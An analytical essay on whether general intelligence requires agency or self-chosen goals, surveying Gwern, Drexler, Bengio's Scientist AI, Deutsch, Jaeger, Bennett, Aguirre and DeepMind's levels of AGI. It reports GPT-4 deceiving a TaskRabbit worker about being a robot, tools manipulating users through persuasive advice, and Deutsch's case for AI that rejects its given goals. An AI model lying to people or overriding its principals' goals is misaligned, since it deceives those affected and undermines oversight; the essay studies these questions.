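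Chess has a clear winner and quick feedback, so it is easy to see when people have become a burden. This is harder to see in accounting. The models in the July 2026 bookkeeping tests rarely got a task right on every try, so it is still worth a minute of an owner's time to check for errors before approving the work. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

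This pressure favours autonomy more than self-direction. The owner saves time when she stops approving each batch, but not when she lets the system decide whether to keep the accounts at all.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

In the technical half, Gwern makes the bolder claim that agency also makes a system better at thinking. Some data and computations are much more useful than others, so a system that chooses well among them gets more from the same amount of data and computation. Because the system can learn from the results of these choices, they suit reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. Gwern finds such choices at every level: which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the network, and which experiments to try in the world.

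Choosing which examples to check can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries, and the running balance is correct up to some entry and wrong from there on. A clerk who checks the middle entry learns which half contains the error, and can find it in ten checks by halving the range each time. A clerk who must check entries in random order needs about 680 checks on average, because both the last correct balance and the first wrong one have to turn up. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

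Choosing actions also exposes a system to situations missing from its data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which according to Gwern raised it from professional to superhuman level. Go programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that people never play them. The problem is harder for a robot arm. Its random movements almost never grip an object, so a fixed collection of them may contain no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat its best attempt with small changes and build on whatever works.

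Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so everything a tool can do is also available to an agent. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set available to an agent, and V is the value of the outcome, then:

max V over A ≥ max V over T

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from exploring. Even then, it shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and Gwern acknowledges that the two could be equal. The proof does not establish which one engineers will build first. Gwern concedes that learned choices are harder to implement and can require much more computing power for training.

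Whether general competence requires an agent depends largely on what counts as an action. Gwern's list includes attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. A translation program with attention chooses which words to weigh most heavily, but it doesn't choose when it runs or what it translates. Most of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation or during training. They are good evidence that engineers should let systems learn to make such choices, but a system can make them all and still do nothing until a person asks it a question.

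Gwern replies that the line between a program and the world is blurred, even for Google Maps. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and the company collects data on the results. The company also presumably tests changes on users to increase use of the service. Gwern suggests that the whole arrangement behaves like an agent with a hidden reward, although its designers meant to build a tool. This fairly describes the company, its program and its users taken together, but much of the agency in that system belongs to people, who decide what the company should maximise and where they want to drive.

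### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general competence does not require a single agent. A collection of AI services could together perform every task, with each service doing bounded work. His main example is translation. A translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job starts with one text and ends with another. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to translate, not to plan for the future.

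No fixed set of services could cover every task, an objection Bostrom had already made to tools. The economy contains too many jobs, and they keep changing, whereas a general system could learn new ones or even discover tasks that need doing. Drexler answers that developing a new service is itself a service. AI can in principle automate any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, so AI can automate the research that produces new services. The collection as a whole then becomes general, because it can produce whatever ability people ask for. The system that develops the services does not have to rewrite itself.

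This separation between development and use also answers much of Gwern's technical argument. Developers can use reinforcement learning, selected data and automated design to produce a system, and then deploy a stable version that does none of these things. For example, makers of self-driving cars can combine a fleet's experience, train a better driving system centrally and send it to every car, so the systems in the cars don't do the learning.

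Drexler also argues that whether a tool would manipulate its user depends on how developers score its advice. Suppose plan X would save a firm $10,000 but the owner has only a 20% chance of accepting it, while plan Y would save $5,000 and has a 90% chance. If the score is the expected saving after the owner hears the advice, Y scores $4,500 and X scores $2,000, and more persuasive wording raises the score of either plan. If the score is the saving that would follow if the owner adopted the plan, X scores higher and persuasive wording makes no difference. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to users for the wrong reasons.

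Drexler and Gwern disagree most directly about economics. Drexler thought that firms would have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that people could guide and monitor research without approving every step. His proposed AI services include agents with specific, bounded tasks and other services that coordinate them, but he saw no need for an agent with open-ended goals that keeps transforming itself.

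Only the part of Bostrom's objection about discovering tasks remains. In Drexler's scheme, development starts when the system interprets a person's request, so someone still has to notice that the firm needs a service for catching duplicate payments. Monitoring could also be a service, but someone would have to request it too, unless the collection of services included a system with initiative.

### How language models turned out

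The first general language models responded to users' prompts. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text and could translate, summarise and write simple programs when asked. Developers later put models inside the agent loop. From about 2024 they also heavily used reinforcement learning on long problems with checkable results, such as programming tasks.

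This order fits Karnofsky's prediction that general systems could start as tools. His separation between choosing an action and executing it also remains in the agent loop, where the model outputs a proposed action and the harness carries it out. If developers have the harness show the action to the user instead, they get something close to his tool. Both this change and its reverse are easy, so the separation does little to stop anyone from turning a tool into an agent.

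His hopes for transparency have fared worse. He imagined a program that displays its options and their scores, but a language model does not normally work from an explicit list of scored actions, and its explanation is itself generated text. People are also poor at checking that text. Gwern reports that the raters who helped train GPT-3 and GPT-4 were easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers.

Gwern had argued that a tool makes its best guess from a fixed set of data and cannot improve much from there. GPT-3 got further on fixed data than this argument suggests. But it also supported the essay's suggestion that a tool might develop agent-like planning, which Gwern had considered mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved able to imitate agents just from predicting text. Imitating an agent for a paragraph is much less than pursuing a goal, but running the model in a loop can turn the imitation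 into actions.

The later use of reinforcement learning is better evidence for Gwern's technical claim. Models trained this way on long problems became better at mathematics and programming, even when users only asked them a question. But they still compute only when a program calls them, so agency during training has contributed more to their competence than agency in use. Nobody can say exactly how much this training contributed, because developers were also increasing data and computing power.

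The economic prediction looks right so far. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes leading AI companies as focused on building agents that can plan and act across almost every human task. Drexler was partly right. Companies sell AI as a service and usually keep training separate from use. But he expected developers to build broad abilities by combining focused ones, whereas a single language model now translates, programs and keeps accounts.

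Whether a tool could match people at every task remains undecided, partly because the answer depends on what counts as a task. A tool can solve an equation as well as an agent can, and it can tell a security guard what to do, but it cannot work the guard's shift. A definition of AGI that covers whole jobs, as Nilsson's employment test did, therefore requires a system that acts toward goals. None of this evidence suggests the system must choose those goals itself.

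### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues agree that many human tasks require agency, but they consider general agents too dangerous to build before anyone knows how to control them. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a second component uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

In their account, agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, regardless of how its answers affected the world. Some forecasts can change what they predict, such as when an election forecast influences voters. In those cases, people could ask what would happen if the system did not exist.

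Besides helping human scientists and AI researchers, the system could check the actions of agents. Suppose a bookkeeping agent proposes to pay an invoice, and Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that the invoice is fraudulent. If the owner has set a limit of 1%, the payment does not go through. This would avoid some of the delay that Gwern described, because a machine would do the checking. The arrangement makes agents safer but still relies on them to do the work.

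A serious objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could ask it how to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This is the agent loop with a different model. They propose to prevent this use with technical safeguards, security around the system and laws. They also accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and they see global coordination as the only solution.

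Gwern's technical argument also implies that a system that takes no actions cannot run the experiments that would teach it most. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could use its probabilities to design experiments for scientists to carry out. That restores much of the benefit of choosing its own data, but makes the process depend on people again. An hour for human approval hardly matters in a six-month drug trial, but if a software test takes two seconds and a person takes a minute to approve it, approval takes up 97% of the time.

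## 2012 to 2026: the argument that general intelligence needs its own goals

The debate over tools and agents was about whether a machine has to act to be competent, and nearly everyone in it assumed that people would set the goals. A smaller group of writers reject that assumption and argue that a system that only pursues goals people give it is not generally intelligent, however well it performs. By their definition, a bookkeeping system that kept perfect accounts for twenty years would not qualify, even if it could also learn any other job its owner gave it.

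### Deutsch: explanation and disobedience

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, made this argument in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He thought the laws of physics allow AGI, but that programmers cannot write a specification for what distinguishes human brains, as they can for everything else a program does. In one of his examples, a programmer who listed the acceptable explanations of dark matter in advance would already have thought of them, so a program that produced one would not have come up with anything new.

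Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, turned this into an argument about goals, which runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. The search for a new explanation has no predetermined objective. The thinker invents objectives along the way and revises them like any other idea.
3. A program that serves a fixed objective cannot consider ideas that conflict with it.
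4. So a general intelligence must be able to choose its own objectives, and to reject the ones that other people give it.

Deutsch illustrates this with chess. Programmers improve a chess program by confining its search to the moves most likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. A chess program can do none of this because its designers left out the capacity to consider such ideas, and Deutsch thinks this omission is what makes it good at chess. Elementary textbooks call the computer a TOM, or "Totally Obedient Moron", whereas he wants a DATA, or "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

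Disobedience is hard to test. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches it as a compulsory subject with an exam at the end of term, but pupils who sit the exam are obeying. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested one possible test of general intelligence, in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains how it did so and why it chose that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. The explanation of why the model chose the problem matters most for his argument, because a model that solved it at Altman's request would not have chosen it.

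Deutsch's claim that obedient programs cannot create new knowledge is much weaker now than it was in 2019. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes how an OpenAI system overturned a conjecture by Paul Erdős earlier in 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic produced the Riemann proof with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the original version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had posed both problems decades earlier, so the AI systems did not need to choose them. Lean also answers the dark matter example, because programmers don't need a list of acceptable answers if they can check an answer they could not have written themselves.

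Deutsch could reply that mathematics suits fixed objectives unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not. Physics has no equivalent test for explanations. In late November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra produced an 83-page paper with a new approach to quantising gravity, and Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating it. Live Science argues that people are still needed to decide which mathematical questions and answers matter. Deutsch's argument is therefore still somewhat persuasive about choosing problems and judging explanations, but not about new knowledge in general.

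### Jaeger: goals that come from staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology. He defines general intelligence by a list of abilities that includes reasoning, learning, common sense, dealing with ambiguity, and setting and adjusting one's own goals. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
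2. Only a system that makes itself can set its own goals.
3. Algorithms do not make themselves. People supply their instructions, their data and the computers they run on.
4. So an algorithm cannot be generally intelligent.

The idea of a system that makes itself comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A cell makes its own proteins and fats, maintains the conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controls what passes through its membrane. These processes keep the cell in existence, which lets them continue. Jaeger calls staying alive an organism's primary goal and notes that nobody gave the organism this goal. A bacterium that swims toward food pursues its own goal, even though it has no thoughts or intentions, whereas a self-driving car acts for the people who built it or ride in it. Jaeger predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological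 laboratory.

Self-manufacture may explain why living things have goals, but it does not by itself explain how some of them came to choose between goals. The bacterium did not choose to stay alive, and it cannot decide to do something else. Its goal is its own only in the sense that it concerns the bacterium's survival, which is very different from self-direction.

Jaeger also claimed that algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, and not common sense or ambiguous situations. Language models now routinely interpret vague instructions, such as "close the March accounts". Chai and Railton say the view that algorithmic systems can yield only what people build or feed into them is increasingly out of date. Jaeger would call the models' handling of such instructions mimicry, because on his account the patterns were already in the training data. That may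 be a reasonable view of what these systems are, but a definition based on task competence does not depend on it.

### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He argues that such a system needs autonomy, agency and motives to prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments, and that it must balance exploring to gain knowledge against acting on what it knows.

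Bennett also objects to treating intelligence as a property of software, separate from goals, as he thinks Legg and Hutter did. He writes success as:

success = f₃(f₂(f₁))

Here f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a firm runs the same bookkeeping program on two computers and only one is connected to the bank, the program succeeds on that one and fails on the other because f₂ is different. The firm's owner is part of f₃, so the result can also change if she changes her mind about what counts as finished accounts. Bennett concludes that claims about success based on the software alone are pointless. He thinks a body already implies goals. He compares whole systems by the tasks they can complete, so system A is more adaptable than system B if A can do everything B can and more.

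This ties goals to intelligence, but it does not require a system to choose its goals. A system whose body runs on energy has a reason to find energy, which nobody chose. Many scientists also work on a question that a laboratory head or funder selected, and decide for themselves which experiments might answer it. Bennett's principles for building adaptable systems include mission command, a military doctrine in which commanders state the aim and let their subordinates work out how to achieve it. A system could meet that standard with autonomy and some initiative. Bennett's definition would exclude a system that waited for instructions before every experiment, but probably not one that accepted somebody else's research question.

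### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) is mainly about who is responsible for what an AI system does. It begins with a 2023 test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision. The testers had given it hints but had not told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether the lie was an action by the machine.

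His answer is a thought experiment about a car factory. A person presses a start button, and the machines build a car without further help. One day a part is missing, so the robots change the design and build a makeshift part out of others, and the finished car differs from the blueprint. Calderonio says the robots didn't decide to do this, but ran a program that already provided for adapting. He argues that an agent can act without outside activation and can refuse or change its purpose afterwards, while an AI system can do neither. He concludes that the system is executing an input, not acting. He accepts that current AI systems have generality, but says they lack agency, which he finds that most definitions of AGI also include.

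Calderonio considers the objection that a car factory is too specialised to represent AGI. He replies that even a factory able to make any object would need somebody to press the button and say what to make. Another objection is that people respond to triggers too. He answers that a man woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed, and that living things act even without an outside trigger. If a programmer added a rule making the machine disobey at random, he says, the machine would still be carrying out the programmer's will. He also rejects the comparison with children, who eventually leave their parents' control, because an AI system needs activation however capable it becomes.

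The thought experiment is most convincing when each press of the button produces one car. It is less convincing for an agent on a timer, which might run for years after one person switches it on. Someone had to start the agent, but every human also exists because of something other people did, and both can then keep acting without new commands.

The argument then has to rest on refusal. Language models refuse some requests, including many that no programmer anticipated, because training gives them general tendencies as well as specific rules. Calderonio would presumably attribute these refusals to the people who trained the model. But by the same reasoning, we would have to attribute a child's refusal to steal to the parents who taught her not to. His conclusion about responsibility does not depend on this point, because someone who starts a system knowing it may behave unpredictably can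 be to blame for the result whether or not the system is an agent.

### Chai and Railton: learning by acting

From the comparison with living things, Chai and Railton draw the more moderate conclusion that some independence is necessary for open-ended learning. They argue that agency and intelligence evolved together. The result of an action can differ from what the agent expected, and the agent learns from the difference. Fixed responses work well in recurring situations, but the more fixed an agent's responses are, the less it can adapt its goals and actions to new ones. They also infer that some independence seems essential to the development of children's intelligence. From the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adult requests that they consider harmful or unfair.

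One of their examples from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human examples and advice, which is good evidence that a system can benefit from finding its own methods. But the developers still set the aim of winning, so AlphaZero is no evidence that a system benefits from choosing its own goals. For that, Chai and Railton rely on evidence from people and other animals. They do not claim that a system whose goals come from outside lacks intelligence.

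The neuroscientists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland also separate the two questions. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes their view that AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", although Suri thinks engineers might build such systems one day. The article also describes the philosopher Jay Richards's argument that machines remain tools for human purposes, however capable they are. If Richards is right, reconciling the bank statement matters only because the owner wants reliable accounts. But the same is true when a human clerk does it, and nobody concludes from this that the clerk is unintelligent.

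### Where goals come from

People's goals have outside causes. Hunger and curiosity evolved, and parents, teachers and friends influence much of what people come to want. If an outside cause prevents a goal from being one's own, then nobody has goals of their own, and by this argument people are not generally intelligent either. But if people's goals are their own despite these causes, then a goal that developers trained into a model might also be the model's own.

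The problem remains even if people choose their goals. Suppose an accountant quits to write novels because she thinks people should create something in their lives. She may have picked up that belief from somebody else. If she chose it, she must have had a reason, and we can ask whether she chose that reason too. Unless the chain of reasons goes on forever, it ends with something she did not choose.

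A definition of AGI that requires a system to have its own goals therefore needs a way to tell which goals are its own without relying on where they first came from. Jaeger's criterion is self-manufacture, which clearly separates organisms from current AI systems. But bacteria manufacture themselves just as people do, so the criterion distinguishes living things from machines better than it distinguishes general from narrow intelligence.

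Deutsch offers a more promising account. He compares creating an AGI to raising a child, and he allows that the program could be completely deterministic, as long as it can consider any idea and revise its objectives by its own methods. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a similar approach to free will. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to see an AI system as an agent that can choose between alternatives, and does not require the system to be unpredictable or its algorithm to be indeterministic. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, focuses on how well a system's goals and representations fit together. On Shea's view, a system becomes more of an agent as it gains ways of keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at a unified purpose, and engineers could provide these through design or training.

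People can revise their goals even though they did not choose the values they started with, because they can use one inherited value to criticise another. A child whose parents taught her to be honest and obedient may disobey when they tell her to lie. She chose neither value, but she still decides which to follow. However, making revision the standard weakens the case against AI systems, because they could also have this ability to some degree, and being an algorithm does not rule it out. Researchers would have to find out how far a given system can revise its goals, and the fact that people trained it would not settle the question.

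### People who follow orders

A bookkeeper might do only what her employer asks, yet learn new rules quickly, work out what vague instructions mean and be able to do anyone's job in the office. It would be odd to call her unintelligent because she has never started a project of her own.

Deutsch's account of prehistory contains a possible answer. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation, but their cultures trained them so thoroughly to conform that almost nothing new appeared. By adulthood, he writes, they had "in effect been reduced to AIs". But he also says these people could think, because nobody can copy a complicated skill such as making a fire without guessing what each step is for. So by his own account, a lifetime of conformity did not remove the underlying ability.

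The obedient bookkeeper shows that people can be generally intelligent without using their ability to choose goals. But she still has that ability, since she could choose to resign, so her case doesn't show that people could be generally intelligent without it. A counterexample would be someone who could not form any goal of her own but did everything else as well as other people.

Some jobs seem to require at least the ability to refuse. If the owner asks the bookkeeper to hide a debt from the tax office, a good bookkeeper says no. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), Deutsch compares an AI system that follows moral rules to a trained dog, which carries out other people's moral judgements without making any. Chai and Railton argue that obedience cannot make an agent safe, because the person giving the orders may be mistaken or abusive. This is a good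 reason to want independent judgement in a bookkeeper. But a bookkeeper who accepts her profession's standards, which other people wrote, can refuse to hide the debt without having invented a goal.

Deutsch also argues that forcing a mind to serve a single aim makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. If so, a system without its own goals should fail at some tasks that people can do, and a sufficiently varied test of competence would reveal this. If such a system passed the test anyway, Deutsch would be wrong that serving a single aim has this effect. Either way, the test would be enough without a separate requirement about goals. A possible exception is choosing what to work on, because a test of competence cannot show initiative.

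### Ability or tendency

Choosing one's own goals may therefore be a propensity as much as a capability. On his blog, Häggström (2022), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, answered a reader who asked whether an aligned AGI, meaning one whose goals fit what people want, could do anything a human could do. He said it could, because that is what being an AGI means. Such a system might be able to abandon the accounts but have no tendency to.

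Bostrom makes a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. One possible final goal is to do what the owner wants. A system with that goal would follow instructions no matter how intelligent it was, so its obedience would not be evidence of low intelligence. Bennett rejects the separation between intelligence and goals on which the thesis depends. Deutsch's argument also conflicts with the thesis, because he thinks a fixed goal limits what a mind can consider.

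In a weak sense, language models can already choose goals. If a user asks one to think of five projects, pick the best and begin, it will do so. Deutsch would object that the model is still obeying the user. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, requires the system to discover a goal that the designers have set but not disclosed, so it does not settle whether a system can choose its own goals.

The distinction between capability and propensity is a good reply to anyone who treats obedience as proof of limited intelligence, but it does not show that an obedient system has an unused ability to choose. A chess program never refuses to play because nothing in it could produce a refusal, while the obedient bookkeeper never refuses because she doesn't want to. A model that always finishes the accounts could be like either of them, and watching it finish more accounts would not show which. An examiner could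 learn more by giving it a good reason to reconsider its goal, for example by letting it discover that the accounts will be used in a fraud.

### Aguirre: autonomy as a danger

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (a wide range of abilities) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he reserves the name AGI for systems that have all three to a high degree. A self-driving car has a good deal of autonomy and skill but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is general and competent but does little on its own.

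He considers this combination dangerous because such a system could replace people and be very hard to control. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, and to face the strictest legal liability for systems that combine them all.

This definition does not depend on where a system's goals come from. An AI system that moves a firm's money against the owner's wishes can do the same damage whether it chose the goal, learned it in training or misunderstood an instruction. The definition also does not imply that a system without autonomy is less intelligent. Aguirre and Deutsch both expect an AGI to be able to act independently. Deutsch calls it immoral to build an AGI that cannot choose its own path, and compares this to raising a child without that ability. But Aguirre would rather that nobody built AGI at all.

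## 2023 to 2026: capability and autonomy on separate scales

Aguirre made autonomy part of the definition of AGI. In *Position*, a 2023 paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had instead rated what a system can do on one scale and how much people let it do alone on another. They based this approach on six principles drawn from a comparison of nine earlier definitions of AGI.

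One principle is that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. A system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI, so the definition would exclude Jaeger's requirement that a system make itself. Another principle is that a definition should concern a system's potential, so a system can be AGI even if nobody deploys it.

A definition of AGI that follows these two principles can hardly require initiative. Suppose two firms use the same bookkeeping system. One lets it investigate anything that looks odd in the ledger, and the other has it wait for questions. The system shows more initiative at the first firm, but it has the same potential at both, so it gets the same rating.

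The other principles are to judge both breadth and depth, to use tasks that people value in real life, to describe a series of levels instead of a single endpoint, and to leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues give two examples of metacognitive tasks, learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.

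### Performance and generality

The capability scale is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
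| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

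From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that closes a set of books better than 60 out of 100 bookkeepers is Competent at that task. If the comparison included everyone, a mediocre program might rank as Expert, because most people have never closed a set of books.

Morris and colleagues rated a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. They did not list the tasks or specify what proportion counts as "most". They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since no individual person is good at everything. They wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can write a complete list of what a general intelligence could do.

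The grid also shows that people who disagree about whether AGI exists may mean different levels. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most paid work, at Virtuoso, and Legg's older definition at Competent. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do many kinds of task. Their standard corresponds to Emerging. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a system's code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

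### Six levels of autonomy

The second scale describes how people and the system divide the work. For each level, the last column below gives the kind of AI that Morris and colleagues thought would make successful use likely.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
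| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess against a program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
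| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

The word "Expert" has a different meaning on each scale. On the performance scale, it means the AI does better than 90% of skilled adults, and on the autonomy scale, it means the AI leads the work.

Most people first used language models at Level 2, where the AI has a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human", in Morris and colleagues' wording. Level 2 does not limit how capable the system can be. A system that understood tax law better than any accountant, but answered only when asked, would be superhuman on the capability scale and at Level 2 on the autonomy scale.

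The wording doesn't specify how much the system can do after a person invokes it. If the owner types "close the March accounts" and the system then works alone for six hours, she has invoked it, which suggests Level 2. But the system also runs the job and asks her for help when it needs any, which suggests Level 4. The levels do not all measure the same thing. Level 1 is about who controls the task, Level 2 about who starts it, and Level 3 partly about who sets the goals. A real system can be high on one of these and low on another. The agent that starts itself every 30 minutes to read its owner's checklist doesn't meet Level 2's condition that a person invoke it, though it may only report that all is well. Later scales, made specifically for AI agents, divide autonomy differently.

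At Level 4 the roles are reversed. During the March close, the system would tell the owner which receipts were missing, ask her how to treat a new lease, and perhaps have her phone the bank. She would answer its questions and correct it. The system would be assigning work as well as carrying out steps, but it could lead the whole job without having decided that the job should be done.

Morris and colleagues' example of Level 4, protein folding, shows that a system can be at that level with little initiative. AlphaFold, the best-known AI system for this task, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. A scientist decides which protein to look at and why, so it is hard to see how AlphaFold drives anything.

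Even Level 5 doesn't clearly require initiative. Morris and colleagues say only that a fully autonomous system would act in line with people's aims without constant oversight, and would know when to consult them. They don't say that it would start tasks unasked, though a personal assistant that never did so would be a poor one. Acting in line with people's aims does seem to rule out the kind of self-direction where the system abandons its assigned task to pursue a goal of its own.

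### Autonomy as a choice about use

Morris and colleagues kept the scales separate because they thought that better capabilities "unlock" new ways of working with AI but don't determine which one people choose. In their example, a car can drive itself anywhere, but people might still want one with no automation to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the drive, or get home when the sensors fail. The choice also affects risk, since they associate autonomy Level 2 with people trusting the AI too much, and Level 5 with the AI pursuing the wrong aims and with concentration of power. A regulator who knew only how capable a system was could not tell which of these risks to worry about.

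Agents built since then support the idea that autonomy is partly a setting. A developer can set Codex to ask before it runs a command, or let it run more commands without asking, with the same model either way.

The order of developments that Morris and colleagues expected has held up less well. They thought autonomous personal assistants would probably have to wait for Virtuoso AGI. But people were already running personal agents on timers in spring 2026, although even the best models still failed most of the tasks in bookkeeping tests that July. Owners can evidently hand over work before a system is good enough to do it. Morris and colleagues could fairly answer that they were predicting successful use, but then a system's level of autonomy is weak evidence of its competence.

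The two scales are less separate than they look, because using autonomy well requires capability. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system knows when to ask for help and can judge what the people around it think and want. An owner can let a system act without approval by changing a setting, but the setting won't give it the judgement to tell which oddities in a ledger deserve an hour's work.

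### The cognitive framework of March 2026

"Levels of AGI" did not include a test. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, published a plan for one. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

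The plan has three stages:

1. Examiners give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and they should vary in format and difficulty. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
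3. For each faculty, examiners work out what percentage of the people the system beats. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then before drawing conclusions.

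This comparison differs from the one in "Levels of AGI", which measures systems against people who have the skill. A system at the 90th percentile of all educated adults in financial knowledge might be well below the median bookkeeper. The wider sample suits a measure of general cognition, but a business owner deciding whether to leave the accounts to a machine needs a comparison with bookkeepers. Burnell and colleagues accept something like this when they say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work.

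They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. This means the same model becomes more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and they admit that this is awkward.

### Setting goals as an ability

The executive functions on the list include "goal setting and maintenance", defined as the ability to set and maintain goals in order to organise and direct action. A system's profile therefore covers its ability to set goals but not its tendency to set them, because the framework excludes propensities. Burnell and colleagues still call propensities a critical area of study.

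That division works well for maintaining goals. An examiner can give a system a goal, interrupt it with other work and see whether it returns to the goal. It also works for the quality of goals. The examiner could give the system a firm's accounts, ask it for three goals for the next quarter and have experienced managers grade them.

It is a poor test of whether a system sets any goals at all, because the instruction "set three goals" prompts the system to do something people often do unprompted in ordinary life. Without the instruction, a system that sets no goal is as hard to interpret as one that never mentions the double payment.

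Some other entries on the list have the same problem. Prospective memory is the ability to carry out a planned action when a cue arises, such as remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. A reminder at that point spoils the test. Stimulus-driven attention, which includes noticing an unexpected change, is similar. A system needs something like it to catch a double payment that nobody mentioned. An examiner can usually assume that human volunteers are trying to do well and would mention what they noticed, but cannot safely assume this of a model.

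Burnell and colleagues suggest a way around this by remarking that propensities, too, can be understood relative to a human baseline. Suppose 100 bookkeepers close the same March accounts, and 60 of them mention the double payment without being asked. If the system mentions it in 10 of 100 runs, it shows less initiative than they do on this job. An examiner could report that figure beside the ten faculties without first deciding whether it measures an ability or a tendency. The framework contains no such figure yet. In March 2026 it was still a plan, and the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition had large gaps.

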